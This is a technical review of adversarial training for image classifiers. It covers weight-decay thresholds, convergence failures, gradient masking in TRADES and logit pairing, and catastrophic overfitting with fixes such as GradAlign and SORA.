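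*Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (2022) compares linear networks with one and two hidden layers, trained without an attacker. With one hidden layer, the weights shrank smoothly to zero near a penalty strength of 0.45, close to the predicted ‖𝔼[*xy*]‖. With two, they jumped to zero near 0.15. The paper suggests replacing the squared norm of the weights with the norm raised to the power *D* + 2, where *D* is the number of hidden layers. As a function of the product of the layers' weights, that penalty has zero slope at zero, so it cannot make a constant output optimal. It would not remove the threshold that comes from the radius ε.

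A network with several outputs can also lose its features one at a time. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) analyzes linear networks with squared error and unlimited data. Each feature is a combination of inputs that predicts a combination of outputs, and increasing the penalty removes the weakest features first. With one hidden layer and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, a penalty coefficient of γ reduces a feature's strength by γ, or to zero if the feature is weaker than that. For example, a coefficient of 0.4 reduces strengths of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.5, 0.1 and 0. With more hidden layers, the features disappear abruptly. A classifier that has stopped separating some of its classes may therefore be partway to a constant output.

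### What carries over to deep networks

The linear thresholds do not apply directly to a deep network, because its worst-case loss is not convex in the weights. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this about their own theorem. For example, if groups of points at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have one label and groups at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have the other, both class averages are zero, so zero weights are optimal for a linear classifier at every radius. But a small ReLU network can separate the classes and resist any maximum-norm attack with ε below 1.

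The threshold carries over to the final layer when the earlier layers are fixed, because the final layer is a linear classifier of the features they compute. If it has biases and is trained on the adversarial loss, zero final weights are optimal exactly when the attacker can give every class the same average features. The attacker may change each image differently, choosing the changes at random if necessary. Training the earlier layers can change the features so that the attacker can no longer do this. The condition therefore does not determine whether the whole network should be constant.

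Any network with biases in its final layer can become a constant classifier by setting that layer's weights to zero and using the biases to predict the class frequencies. Biases make a constant output more competitive when classes are unequal. With two classes split 90% to 10%, its loss is 0.325, less than half the 0.693 for equal classes. But biases do not always change the threshold. Ziyin and colleagues report that their results remain the same with a bias in each layer if the inputs and targets both average zero.

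Normalization layers weaken the argument that weight decay can make a constant classifier optimal. If a normalization layer follows *v*·*x*, shrinking *v* can reduce its penalty almost to zero without changing the output. This leaves only (λ/2)*u*², whose slope is zero at *u* = 0. The joint threshold for ε and λ then disappears, although a large enough ε still makes zero optimal. But normalization layers usually have their own trainable scale. If weight decay also applies to that scale, its product with *u* has the same kind of penalty as before, and a threshold for λ returns.

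Experiments on nonlinear networks support the general pattern more than they support the formulas. Ziyin and colleagues increased the weight decay of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 until it performed no better than a trivial model, which never happened with a linear regressor. *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks* (2025) reports several transitions in an MNIST classifier as the squared penalty changed, and links them to the learning and unlearning of features. At each transition, two solutions have equal total loss, and a stronger penalty favors the one with smaller weights. According to *Phase Transitions between Accuracy Regimes in L2 regularized Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the account based on linear networks extends to nonlinear ones only near the transition. None of these experiments includes an attacker, so they do not test how the threshold for λ changes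 with ε or β in a deep network.

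## Why can training fail to converge when a better solution exists?

Training at a large radius can fail even when better weights exist, because the gradients near the starting weights are too small, a whole layer stops responding to the input, or the steps are too large for the curvature of the loss. On MNIST at ε = 0.4, Liu and colleagues found that narrow networks never learned when trained at the full radius from the start, but learned well when the radius rose gradually. At the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255, standard networks learn without a gradual increase.

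### Small gradients early, large gradients late

Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using PGD attacks at several radii. During the first 2,000 steps, larger radii gave smaller gradients, and the error on attacked training images fell more slowly. At large radii, the weights stayed near their starting values. In the last 2,000 steps, the gradient almost vanished when training without an attack, but at larger radii it stayed larger and the weights kept moving. MNIST networks behaved the same way in their first and last 500 steps.

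The linear classifiers discussed earlier suggest why the early gradients are small. For one weight near zero with 𝔼[*yx*] = 0.3, the slope of the worst-case loss shrinks from −0.15 without an attack to −0.005 at ε = 0.29. Training can therefore be very slow at radii where a useful solution still exists. This calculation does not apply directly to deep networks, but they also start with small weights.

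Large gradients late in training do not necessarily mean the model is poor. In the one-weight example of oscillation at ε = 1.2, the gradient never approaches zero. But with a learning rate of 0.1, the loss stays below 0.71 once the weight is oscillating, which is close to the minimum of 0.693.

### Layers whose units are all inactive

A ReLU unit with a negative input is inactive and passes no gradient back. Adversarial training favors inactive units, since a change to the image cannot pass through them. Liu and colleagues describe a case in which every unit in one layer is inactive for all the training images. The later layers then receive the same input for every image, so the network gives every image the same output. The loss passes no gradient to the inactive layer or the layers before it, so no gradient from the loss can reactivate the layer.

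Training usually fails this way in narrow networks at large radii. Suppose each channel in a layer has an 80% chance of becoming inactive, independently of the others. The chance that all the channels become inactive is 41% with 4 channels, but only 0.08% with 32. The first layer of the MNIST network has 4 channels in the narrowest version that failed to learn and 32 in the standard version. In networks with skip connections, such as ResNet-18, the signal can also bypass an inactive layer.

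### Why the gradient can jump

The worst-case input depends on the classifier's weights. If two changes to an image are almost equally damaging, a tiny change in the weights can switch which one is worse. The loss hardly changes at the switch, but its gradient can jump because training now uses a different input.

Proposition 2 of Liu and colleagues limits the size of this jump. For two sets of weights θ₁ and θ₂,

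$$\|\nabla\mathcal L_\varepsilon(\theta_1)-\nabla\mathcal L_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\|\le L_{\theta\theta}\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|+2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}$$

Here $\mathcal L_\varepsilon$ is the worst-case loss. $L_{\theta\theta}$ limits how fast the gradient with respect to the weights changes as the weights change, and $L_{\theta x}$ limits how fast it changes as the input changes. In ordinary training ε is zero, so the gradients at two nearby settings of the weights must be similar. With an attack, they can differ by up to 2ε$L_{\theta x}$ however close the settings are, because the two worst inputs can lie on opposite sides of the allowed set. In the one-weight example, $L_{\theta x}$ is ½ near zero, so the bound at ε = 1.2 is 1.2, which equals the jump from −0.1 to 1.1.

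The proposition assumes a smooth loss, which excludes ReLU networks. For ReLU networks, Liu and colleagues add constants for the jumps that the ReLUs cause, but the term that grows with ε remains. The same argument applies to a separate robustness term with weight β, where the possible jump is also proportional to β.

### What Theorem 2 does and does not guarantee

Theorem 2 considers *T* steps of stochastic gradient descent, each of size 1/($L_{\theta\theta}$√*T*). In ordinary training with a smooth loss, the gradients become small as *T* grows. With an attack, the theorem only limits how often they are large. As printed, it states that for large *T* and any *c* of at least 2,

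$$P\big(\|\nabla\mathcal L_\varepsilon(\theta_t)\|>c\,\varepsilon L_{\theta x}\big)<\frac{4}{c^2-2c+4}$$

The last step of the proof actually gives a limit of 4/(*c* − 2)². At *c* = 6, this raises the limit from 14% to 25%. For *c* up to 4, it is at least 100%, so the theorem gives no useful limit for gradients shorter than 4ε$L_{\theta x}$. The proof also replaces the average length of the noisy gradient with the length of the true gradient, which can be shorter.

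The evidence that gradients stay large in adversarial training comes from the experiments. Liu and colleagues call the gradients "non-vanishing", but the theorem sets only an upper limit on their size, so training may still converge.

### Curvature and the largest stable step

Liu and colleagues also measured the curvature of the loss at the end of training by estimating the 20 largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the weights. A large eigenvalue means that the gradient changes quickly in some direction. The eigenvalues were higher at larger radii on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, even after a correction for the scale of the loss.

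In a two-class linear model, an attack can increase the curvature of the logistic loss by lowering the margin, because that curvature is highest at a margin of zero. An attack that lowers the margin from 2 to 1 raises the curvature from 0.105 to 0.197. Liu and colleagues prove that if such a model has weights of fixed norm and classifies all the attacked examples correctly, curvature rises with ε in every direction.

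One experiment tested the link between curvature and changes in the worst input by moving a trained network's weights a short distance in opposite directions and comparing the attacks that PGD found at each end. Along a random direction, the attacks were nearly identical and robust error did not change. Along the direction of highest curvature, the attacks differed much more and robust error rose sharply. This fits the explanation that gradients jump when the worst input switches, although the experiment doesn't show which change causes the other.

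High curvature limits the size of a stable step. Suppose that in some direction the classification loss has curvature 5 and the robustness term has curvature 3. Near a minimum at θ = 0, the objective is ½(5 + 3β)θ², and each step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

$$\theta\leftarrow\big(1-\eta(5+3\beta)\big)\theta$$

The weight approaches zero only if η(5 + 3β) is below 2. At η = 0.1, this requires β below 5:

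| β | Curvature | Multiplier per step | Distance after 20 steps, starting from 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.2 | almost 0 |
| 4 | 17 | −0.7 | 0.000008 |
| 5 | 20 | −1 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 23 | −1.3 | 1.9 |

The solution at θ = 0 is the same for every β, but training moves away from it at β = 6. A smaller learning rate prevents this. At β = 20, it must be below 0.031. Momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one, raises the limit. With the common fraction of 0.9 and η = 0.1, training is stable for β below 11. In a real network the curvature varies, so an unstable step may move the weights to a flatter region instead of making them grow forever.

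### Why weight decay usually fails by underfitting

Weight decay adds λ to the curvature. At λ = 5 × 10⁻⁴, it lowers the limit on β in the table from 5 to 4.9998. At a learning rate of 0.1, the limit for weight decay alone is λ = 20, or 38 with momentum.

Weight decay can stop the model from fitting the data even when λ is far below the stability limit. Suppose the classification loss has a curvature of 0.01 for some weight, whose best value is 1. Adding the penalty moves the best value to 0.01/(0.01 + λ), which is 0.95 at λ = 5 × 10⁻⁴, 0.5 at λ = 0.01 and 0.17 at λ = 0.05. The last of these λ values is still 400 times below the stability limit, but the weight has lost most of its effect. Training then looks smooth, with small weights and a high classification loss.

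Even at an ordinary λ, weight decay can destabilize training when a normalization layer follows a set of weights. Halving those weights quadruples the loss's curvature with respect to them, so as weight decay gradually shrinks them, a learning rate that was stable can become unstable.

### Does exact theory give a usable step size?

*Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, July 2026) derives a step-size limit for linear regression against a Euclidean attacker. The analysis assumes normally distributed inputs, uses each example once, and becomes exact as the number of input dimensions grows.

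In ordinary regression, the steps shrink as the prediction error shrinks. Under attack, even a perfectly fitted point keeps pushing the weights. Sabelli expresses this as an effective learning rate:

$$\eta_{\text{eff}}=\eta\left(1+\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{\|w\|}{s}\right)$$

where *s* is the root-mean-square error on clean inputs. With ε = 0.5 and ‖*w*‖ = 1, the effective rate is 1.4 times the nominal rate at *s* = 1 and 5 times at *s* = 0.1. A learning rate that works early in training can thus become too high as the fit improves.

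Sabelli gives a formula for the largest learning rate that still moves the weights toward the optimum. It cannot be used in practice because it requires the true weights, the covariance of the inputs, and the weights that are best under attack, which are what training is meant to find. Sabelli therefore calls the resulting schedules idealized. The formula does show that the largest rate falls to zero at the optimum, so no constant rate guarantees that every step brings the weights closer. Ordinary regression without noise does have such a constant rate. A constant rate can still bring adversarial training near the optimum, but the result is a reason to lower the rate late in training.

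### Raising the radius gradually

Liu and colleagues compared a constant radius with two schedules that increase it from zero, one linearly and one along a cosine curve. On MNIST, the scheduled radius reached its target of 0.4 after about 50 or 60 of the 100 epochs. The table lists accuracies calculated from their error rates for the standard-width network. AutoPGD is AutoAttack's version of PGD, used here with cross-entropy loss.

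| Radius during training | Clean | PGD, 50 steps | AutoPGD, 100 steps | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 98.44% | 91.42% | 84.82% | 80.42% |
| Cosine schedule | 98.92% | 93.36% | 85.64% | 83.22% |
| Linear schedule | 98.94% | 93.31% | 86.09% | 82.95% |

The schedules improved accuracy by about two points under PGD and more than two and a half under Square Attack. The gains under AutoPGD were within the variation between runs. These differences understate the value of a schedule, because the table uses a network and a learning rate that also work with a constant radius. Schedules worked over a broader range of learning rates and with networks an eighth and a quarter as wide, which failed to converge at a constant radius.

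In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020) found that their MNIST network could not reduce the training loss at a constant radius ε above about 0.35. When they raised ε by 0.01 per epoch, the network reached 91% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.4. They report that changing the learning rate, optimizer or architecture made no major difference. But Liu and colleagues' network learned at a constant ε of 0.4 with the same optimizer, Adam, and a learning rate ten times lower, so 0.35 is not a general limit for MNIST.

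Pang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with PGD on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and found that raising either the perturbation radius or the learning rate from zero over the first 10, 15 or 20 epochs had almost no effect.

| Warm-up | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.52% | 48.51% |
| Radius, 10 epochs | 82.64% | 48.44% |
| Radius, 15 epochs | 82.75% | 48.17% |
| Radius, 20 epochs | 82.78% | 48.48% |
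| Learning rate, 10 epochs | 82.45% | 48.26% |
| Learning rate, 15 epochs | 82.64% | 48.12% |
| Learning rate, 20 epochs | 82.31% | 48.37% |

The two findings are compatible if a schedule mainly helps training get started. The CIFAR-10 network learned without warm-up, so warm-up had no failure to fix. Liu and colleagues did gain 1.0 to 1.5 points of PGD accuracy from schedules with ResNet-18 at the same radius, but they increased the radius over half of the 200 epochs and tested the final model. Their final model trained with a constant radius had 45.0% accuracy under ten-step PGD, while Pang and colleagues' best checkpoint had 53.6%. Robust overfitting had probably lowered the 45.0% figure, and the schedules may have reduced this overfitting because they left fewer epochs at the full radius.

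Liu and colleagues also reset the learning rate and radius twice during training, which split it into three periods. They saved a model at the end of each period and combined the three models' predictions. With a constant radius, this raised the accuracy of ResNet-18 under PGD by 6.0 points. Adding a radius schedule raised it by another 0.4 points, so most of the improvement came from combining models and resetting the learning rate.

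### Starting from a model trained at a smaller radius

Shaeiri and colleagues trained a network on MNIST at ε = 0.3, then for five more epochs at 0.4. Its accuracy under PGD at 0.4 was 90%, compared with 15% for a published model trained only at 0.3. The 90% may be too high, because Liu and colleagues' networks were about ten points less accurate under Square Attack than under PGD at this radius. But Shaeiri and colleagues report that their model also withstood attacks that don't use gradients.

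On CIFAR-10, continuing training from a radius of 8/255 to 16/255 gave 32% accuracy at the larger radius and 75% on clean images, compared with 18% and 87% for a published model trained only at 8/255. Continuing directly to 32/255 gave 16% robust and 33% clean accuracy, not far above the 10% of a constant classifier. Gradual schedules did not work on CIFAR-10 in these experiments because the resulting models either had poor robust accuracy or overfitted.

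To see why the starting point mattered, Shaeiri and colleagues computed the worst-case loss along the straight line between the initial and final weights. When the initial weights were random, the loss along this line was convex at small radii but not at large ones. When they came from a model already trained at ε = 0.3, it was close to convex at the larger radius too. Training does not follow a straight line, so this only suggests that training from random weights meets obstacles. The local minimum at zero weights in the deep linear networks discussed earlier is such an obstacle, because training that starts too close to it cannot reach a better solution farther away.

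Starting adversarial training from an ordinarily trained model did not help. Xing, Song and Cheng offer a possible explanation in *Phase Transition from Clean Training to Adversarial Training*. They looked for paths of low clean loss between an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and adversarially trained ones. As the training radius grew, the adversarially trained network moved out of the low-loss region around the ordinary one. They estimate that the two kinds of training begin to differ substantially at a radius of about 0.5/255, where the adversarial training loss reaches the ordinary model's clean test loss of 0.18. The usual radius is 8/255.

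### Lowering the learning rate and clipping gradients

A lower learning rate makes training more stable but slower to leave a region of small gradients. Liu and colleagues also tried raising the learning rate from zero over the first ten epochs on MNIST, with the radius fixed at 0.4. A final rate of 10⁻⁴ gave a worse result than a radius schedule. With 3 × 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻³, some runs did well and others failed to converge.

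Gradient clipping shortens any gradient longer than a chosen limit. In the quadratic example with β = 10, the curvature is 35 and a learning rate of 0.1 makes the weight grow 2.5-fold per step. If the limit is 1, no step can exceed 0.1, so a weight that starts at 0.95 falls to 0.05 in nine steps and then alternates between 0.05 and −0.05 forever. Clipping keeps the weight from diverging, but the learning rate would still have to fall for the weight to converge.

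Clipping is more useful when the gradient jumps. In the one-weight example at ε = 1.2, limiting the gradient to 0.1 reduces the largest step from about 0.11 to 0.01. Clipping doesn't help a model stuck near its starting point, because gradients there are already small. It also can't reactivate an inactive layer, where the gradient is zero.

### Signs that tell the failures apart

The training loss alone is often not enough to identify the problem, so it helps to record the gradient and the size of the weights for each layer.

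| Failure | Training loss | Gradients and weights | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps too large | Rises sharply or becomes infinite | Both grow | Resume from an earlier checkpoint with a tenth of the learning rate |
| Stuck near the start | Near ln *K* | Small but nonzero gradients, weights near their initial values | Start from a model trained at a smaller radius |
| Inactive layer | Near ln *K* | No loss gradient before the layer | Check whether the layer outputs zero for every training image |
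| Oscillation | Fluctuates without a trend | Large gradients, bounded weights | Lower the learning rate and see whether the loss settles |
| Too much weight decay | Smooth but high | Small or shrinking weights | Reduce λ and see whether training accuracy rises |

Here *K* is the number of classes, and ln *K* is the loss of the best constant classifier when the classes are equally common. This loss is 0.69 for two classes, 2.30 for ten and 4.61 for a hundred. The TRADES objective has the same value for this classifier, apart from any weight penalty. When the classes are not equally common, the loss is lower and equals −Σπₖ ln πₖ, where πₖ is the frequency of class *k*.

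An untrained network can also have a loss near ln *K*. Liu and colleagues measured an average loss between 2.303 and 2.307 for ten sets of random weights on CIFAR-10, at radii from 0 to 8/255. A loss of 2.30 after several epochs may therefore mean that training has not left its starting point, that a layer is inactive, or that a constant classifier is the best solution. Computing the full objective with another model's weights, as described earlier, can rule out the last explanation.

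## Can a poorly chosen weight make a model look robust when it is not?

Yes. If the robustness weight β is too small, TRADES can produce a model that does well under PGD but badly under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, models trained with β = 1 had higher clean accuracy than models trained with β = 6 and came within one percentage point of them under ten-step PGD. But the β = 1 models had less than 5% accuracy under AutoAttack. Logit pairing and single-step adversarial training can give similarly misleading results.

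### Same settings, different seeds

In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 at ε = 8/255 with β = 3, batches of 256 images and a constant learning rate of 0.1. The two runs in the next table differ only in their random seed.

| Test | Regular run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 53.63% | 55.93% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 24.41% | 28.72% |
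| AutoPGD, cross-entropy | 23.93% | 19.24% |
| FAB | 21.67% | 19.20% |
| Square Attack | 24.26% | 12.15% |
| AutoAttack | 20.27% | 10.42% |

Anyone comparing clean and PGD accuracy would pick the unstable model, which is about half as robust under AutoAttack. Square Attack causes most of the drop in accuracy, although it uses no gradients and so has less information than PGD. When an attack with less information does much better, the usual explanation is gradient masking, so the gradients are probably misleading. In the earlier example from Croce and Hein, the gradients had rounded to zero. Here the loss surface around the images is jagged, so the gradients lead PGD to small bumps and away from the inputs that would fool the model.

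Li and colleagues call a run unstable if its PGD accuracy is at least 8 points above its accuracy under Square Attack. They trained ten models for each combination of settings and counted the unstable ones:

| β | Batch 128, rate 0.1 | Batch 256, rate 0.1 | Batch 512, rate 0.1 | Batch 128, rate 0.05 | Batch 128, rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
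| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At β = 3, the number of unstable runs rose with the ratio of learning rate to batch size. No run was unstable when this ratio was 0.0002 or less, 17 of 20 were unstable at 0.0004, and all ten were unstable at 0.0008. A higher ratio makes the weight updates noisier, so noise may help trigger the failure. At β = 1, every run failed regardless of the ratio.

Instability also depends on the dataset. With batches of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1, one of six CIFAR-10 runs was unstable at β = 1, and none at β = 3 or 6. On Tiny ImageNet, two of three runs were unstable at β = 1, all three at β = 3 and none at β = 6. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of classes. CIFAR-100 also has a tenth as many images per class as CIFAR-10, so the experiments don't separate the effect of the number of classes from that of the number of images per class.

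Lowering the learning rate during training, as most people do, helps at β = 3 but not at β = 1. The following CIFAR-100 results are averages of three runs in which the rate fell tenfold at epochs 100 and 150.

| β | Unstable runs | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 3 | 62.7% | 28.8% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 0 of 3 | 58.6% | 28.5% | 22.9% |
| 6 | 0 of 3 | 55.7% | 29.4% | 24.4% |

Setting β = 1 lowers robust accuracy by about 20 points, but PGD shows a drop of only 0.6 points. Clean accuracy rises by 7 points, so β = 1 looks like a good choice when judged by PGD. This casts some doubt on the small-β results of Zhang and colleagues and of Ma and colleagues, who measured robustness there only with gradient-based attacks. Both used CIFAR-10, where unstable runs are rarer, so the overall pattern they found probably holds, but a similar sweep on CIFAR-100 could be badly wrong.

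### How training can obstruct its own attack

The attack in TRADES increases the same KL divergence that training then reduces. Training can reduce it by making the network less sensitive to every allowed change, which is real robustness, or by shaping the loss surface so that the attack's ten-step search misses harmful changes that still exist.

Li and colleagues found signs that the attack's search was harmless in their unstable run. Accuracy on attacked training images briefly rose above accuracy on clean ones, so the attack was making images easier to classify. In the epoch when the instability began, the gradient of the KL term spiked in several batches while the gradient of the classification loss stayed fairly steady.

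They also replaced the attack with ordinary PGD, which increases cross-entropy, and kept the KL term in the loss. The gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy returned to 4 points, as in a regular run. AutoAttack accuracy was 20.0%, about the same as in regular runs, but clean accuracy dropped from 53.4% to 50.3%. This is good evidence that the choice of attack matters, though it doesn't explain why a small β makes the failure more likely.

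One possible explanation is that masking raises the classification loss less than real robustness does. As an invented example, suppose both would lower the KL by 0.2, but real robustness would raise the classification loss by 0.4 and masking by only 0.05. Real robustness then reduces the total loss only when β is above 2, while masking reduces it whenever β is above 0.25, so at β = 1 only masking reduces the total loss. At a larger β, the network also becomes less sensitive to real changes, which leaves less KL for masking to remove. The higher clean accuracy of the unstable run fits this explanation, which is still a conjecture.

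### Detecting and repairing an unstable run

To detect masking during training, Li and colleagues use a score called the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), which measures how much further the loss could rise if it were linear around the attack's final point $x^k$:

$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x^k)=\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x\ell(x^k)\|_1-(x^k-x)^\top\nabla_x\ell(x^k)$$

For a single input value with ε = 0.1, suppose the attack ends at the edge, 0.1 above the clean value, where the slope is 2. The score is then 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, and the attack cannot improve on that point. If the attack ends 0.02 above the clean value, where the slope is −2, the score is 0.2 + 0.04 = 0.24. The score is also zero when the gradient is zero, so it would not detect the kind of masking that Croce and Hein described.

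In one unstable run, the score rose sharply at epoch 102, while PGD accuracy hardly changed. Some runs later recovered without intervention. In one of them, clean training accuracy dipped and the score fell almost to zero, both at epoch 142. Li and colleagues suggest that a difficult batch caused a large weight update, which moved the network out of the jagged region.

Their remedy imitates this recovery:

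1. After each epoch, compute the score on validation images.
2. If it exceeds a threshold, add Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch, which is about 5% of the epoch at a batch size of 256.
3. Never keep a checkpoint whose score exceeds the threshold.

The remedy raised average AutoAttack accuracy from 12.9% to 20.0% on the seeds that had produced unstable runs. Regular runs averaged 20.1%. Clean accuracy was 52.9%, half a point below regular runs. Some of the improvement may come from the checkpoint rule alone, because choosing the checkpoint with the highest PGD accuracy favors epochs with masking. But in the plotted run, the score returned to normal after the noisy batches, so the noise seems to have helped too.

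Adversarial weight perturbation, which trains a network to withstand small changes to its weights, increased the number of unstable runs at β = 3 from seven to all ten. Those ten runs averaged 31.8% accuracy under PGD and 16.2% under AutoAttack.

Li and colleagues conclude that TRADES is not a fully trustworthy baseline for classification with many classes without the remedy. This warning is fair for β = 1 but seems too strong for β = 6, where only two of the 50 CIFAR-100 runs in the table of counts were unstable.

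### Logit pairing

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) proposed a similar term before TRADES. The term penalizes the difference between the logits for a clean image and its attacked version, and its coefficient plays the same role as β. The paper reported 27.9% accuracy under attack on ImageNet at ε = 16/255, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training on a mixture of clean and attacked images. The attacks aimed at a chosen wrong class and took at most ten steps.

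Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye attacked the ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released (*Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, 2018). Increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 reduced the model's accuracy considerably. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the model assigned 98.6% of the images to the attacker's chosen class. The loss surface was often bumpier than that of an ordinary model, so the attack took longer but still succeeded. Kannan and colleagues replied that their published figures came from different, unreleased models.

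Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, point out that the released model learned to classify from clean images only, whereas Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended combining logit pairing with adversarial training. Mosbach and colleagues therefore tested several such combinations, along with two methods from Kannan and colleagues' paper that need no attack during training. Clean logit pairing penalizes differences between the logits of random pairs of clean images, and logit squeezing penalizes the size of the logits. The table compares the default PGD attack with a much stronger one with more and larger steps and many random starting points. The attack radius is 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10.

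| Training | MNIST, default | MNIST, strong | CIFAR-10, default | CIFAR-10, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 88.9% | 23.6% | 10.7% |
| PGD adversarial training | 95.2% | 88.0% | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| PGD training with adversarial logit pairing | 96.6% | 85.7% | 19.0% | 6.4% |

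On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing looks like the best of the five methods under the default attack but has almost no robustness under stronger attacks. Adversarial logit pairing stays more robust, and on its own it remains 4 points ahead of PGD training. Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether this lead is real or their strongest attack still misses some image changes that would fool the model. They used 1,000 test images, so the one-point lead on MNIST means little.

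Surviving one attack that doesn't compute gradients is weak evidence against gradient masking. A single run of SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs on randomly changed inputs, left logit squeezing with 54.1% accuracy, while the strong attack on the MNIST networks needed 10,000 random starts. The counts of unstable TRADES runs depend on Square Attack alone, so they could be too low.

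Kannan and colleagues varied the coefficient and found that any value between about 0.2 and 1 gave similar results on MNIST. On SVHN, most values from 0.5 to 1 worked, while values above 2 were no better than adversarial training alone. They measured these results with a single attack run of 40 steps on MNIST and 10 on SVHN, so the useful range may be where the penalty best obstructs a short attack. Mosbach and colleagues used fixed coefficients, so their tests can't show whether this is the case.

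For logit squeezing, the penalty itself appears to make the model look more robust than it is. Training on MNIST images with added noise gave about 25% accuracy under the default attack, and adding the penalty raised this to 86.4%. When Mosbach and colleagues trained their own version with a coefficient of 0.5, its accuracy under the strong attack was 5.0%.

Li and colleagues see TRADES as related to logit pairing, but the two methods use different attacks. Kannan and colleagues' attack for logit pairing increases the classification loss, while the TRADES attack increases the same divergence that training reduces. Masking can evidently arise even when the attack and the robustness term target different quantities.

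### Catastrophic overfitting

Training with FGSM can make a model look robust when it is not, even without a separate robustness term. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked a ResNet-18 during FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Around epoch 23, its accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. De Palma and colleagues also saw this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, at this radius.

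FGSM finds the worst input only if the gradient stays the same throughout the allowed radius. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure this with gradient alignment, the cosine similarity between the gradients at the image and at a random point within the radius. Gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. After that, FGSM's single step no longer found damaging inputs, and the network could do well in training by correctly classifying only the points where the step landed.

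The failure can occur even in a small network. In a network with one layer of four filters, one filter became an edge detector that amplified tiny differences between neighboring pixels. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

Starting FGSM from a random point makes the problem appear at a larger radius but doesn't remove it. On CIFAR-10, it extended the largest workable radius from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero. Andriushchenko and Flammarion show that the random start helps mainly by making the average perturbation smaller. With early stopping at ε = 8/255, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 reached 45.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.6% for the version with a random start.

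GradAlign adds a coefficient times (1 − alignment) to the loss. If collapse reduces alignment from 0.95 to 0.05, this penalty rises by 0.09 with a coefficient of 0.1 and by 0.9 with a coefficient of 1. If collapse also lowered the single-step loss by 1, the coefficient would have to exceed about 1.1 for the collapsed network to have the higher total loss. A smaller coefficient might still keep training from reaching that network.

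Too large a coefficient should cause a different problem from a large β. The penalty depends only on the direction of the gradient, so it is zero for a linear classifier, however steep. A very large coefficient would therefore push the network toward a linear function of its input and reduce its accuracy, without making its output constant.

In the original experiments, GradAlign prevented catastrophic overfitting on CIFAR-10 at every radius tested, up to 32/255, although training took about three times as long as with FGSM alone. But Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* that all three of their GradAlign runs at 16/255 collapsed, with a final accuracy of 70.9% on clean images and 0% under PGD. A coefficient too small for their training schedule could explain the disagreement, but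 so could other differences in the setup.

### Weight penalties and adaptive steps

Weight decay did not prevent the collapse either. When Zhao and colleagues added a penalty on the squared weights to single-step training in an April 2026 ablation, the model still lost its robustness late in training. The curves are averages of three runs, and the result doesn't rule out every value of λ. But it fits their observation that collapsed networks contain a few weights far larger than the rest. Weight decay shrinks all weights by the same fraction, so a λ large enough to remove the outliers may also damage the ordinary weights.

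Their alternative adds, for every weight *w* in a convolutional layer whose average absolute weight is *m*, roughly

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{|w-m|}{m}-10\Big)\,|w-m|$$

The exponential factor is about 0.0001 for a weight of 2*m*, 2.7 for 12*m* and 8,100 for 20*m*, so the penalty barely affects ordinary weights but acts strongly on outliers. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255, all three runs that combined the penalty with a random-start FGSM attack stayed stable, with 74.8% clean accuracy and 15.7% under AutoAttack. Without the penalty, the same training ended at 0% under AutoAttack. The constant 10 also needs tuning, since a lower value penalizes ordinary weights and a higher one fails to penalize some outliers.

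SORA, the June 2026 method from Teymourian and colleagues, has no penalty coefficient and changes the size of the attack step instead. It compares the gradient at the start of the attack with the gradient at the attacked image, which training computes anyway, and keeps a running measure of their agreement, *v*, which equals 1 when the gradient has not changed. The maximum step for the next batch is the smaller of 2ε and 0.02/(1 − *v*), and each input value gets a random step between zero and that maximum. At ε = 8/255, the maximum is 0.063 while *v* is above 0.68 and falls to 0.04 at *v* = 0.5.

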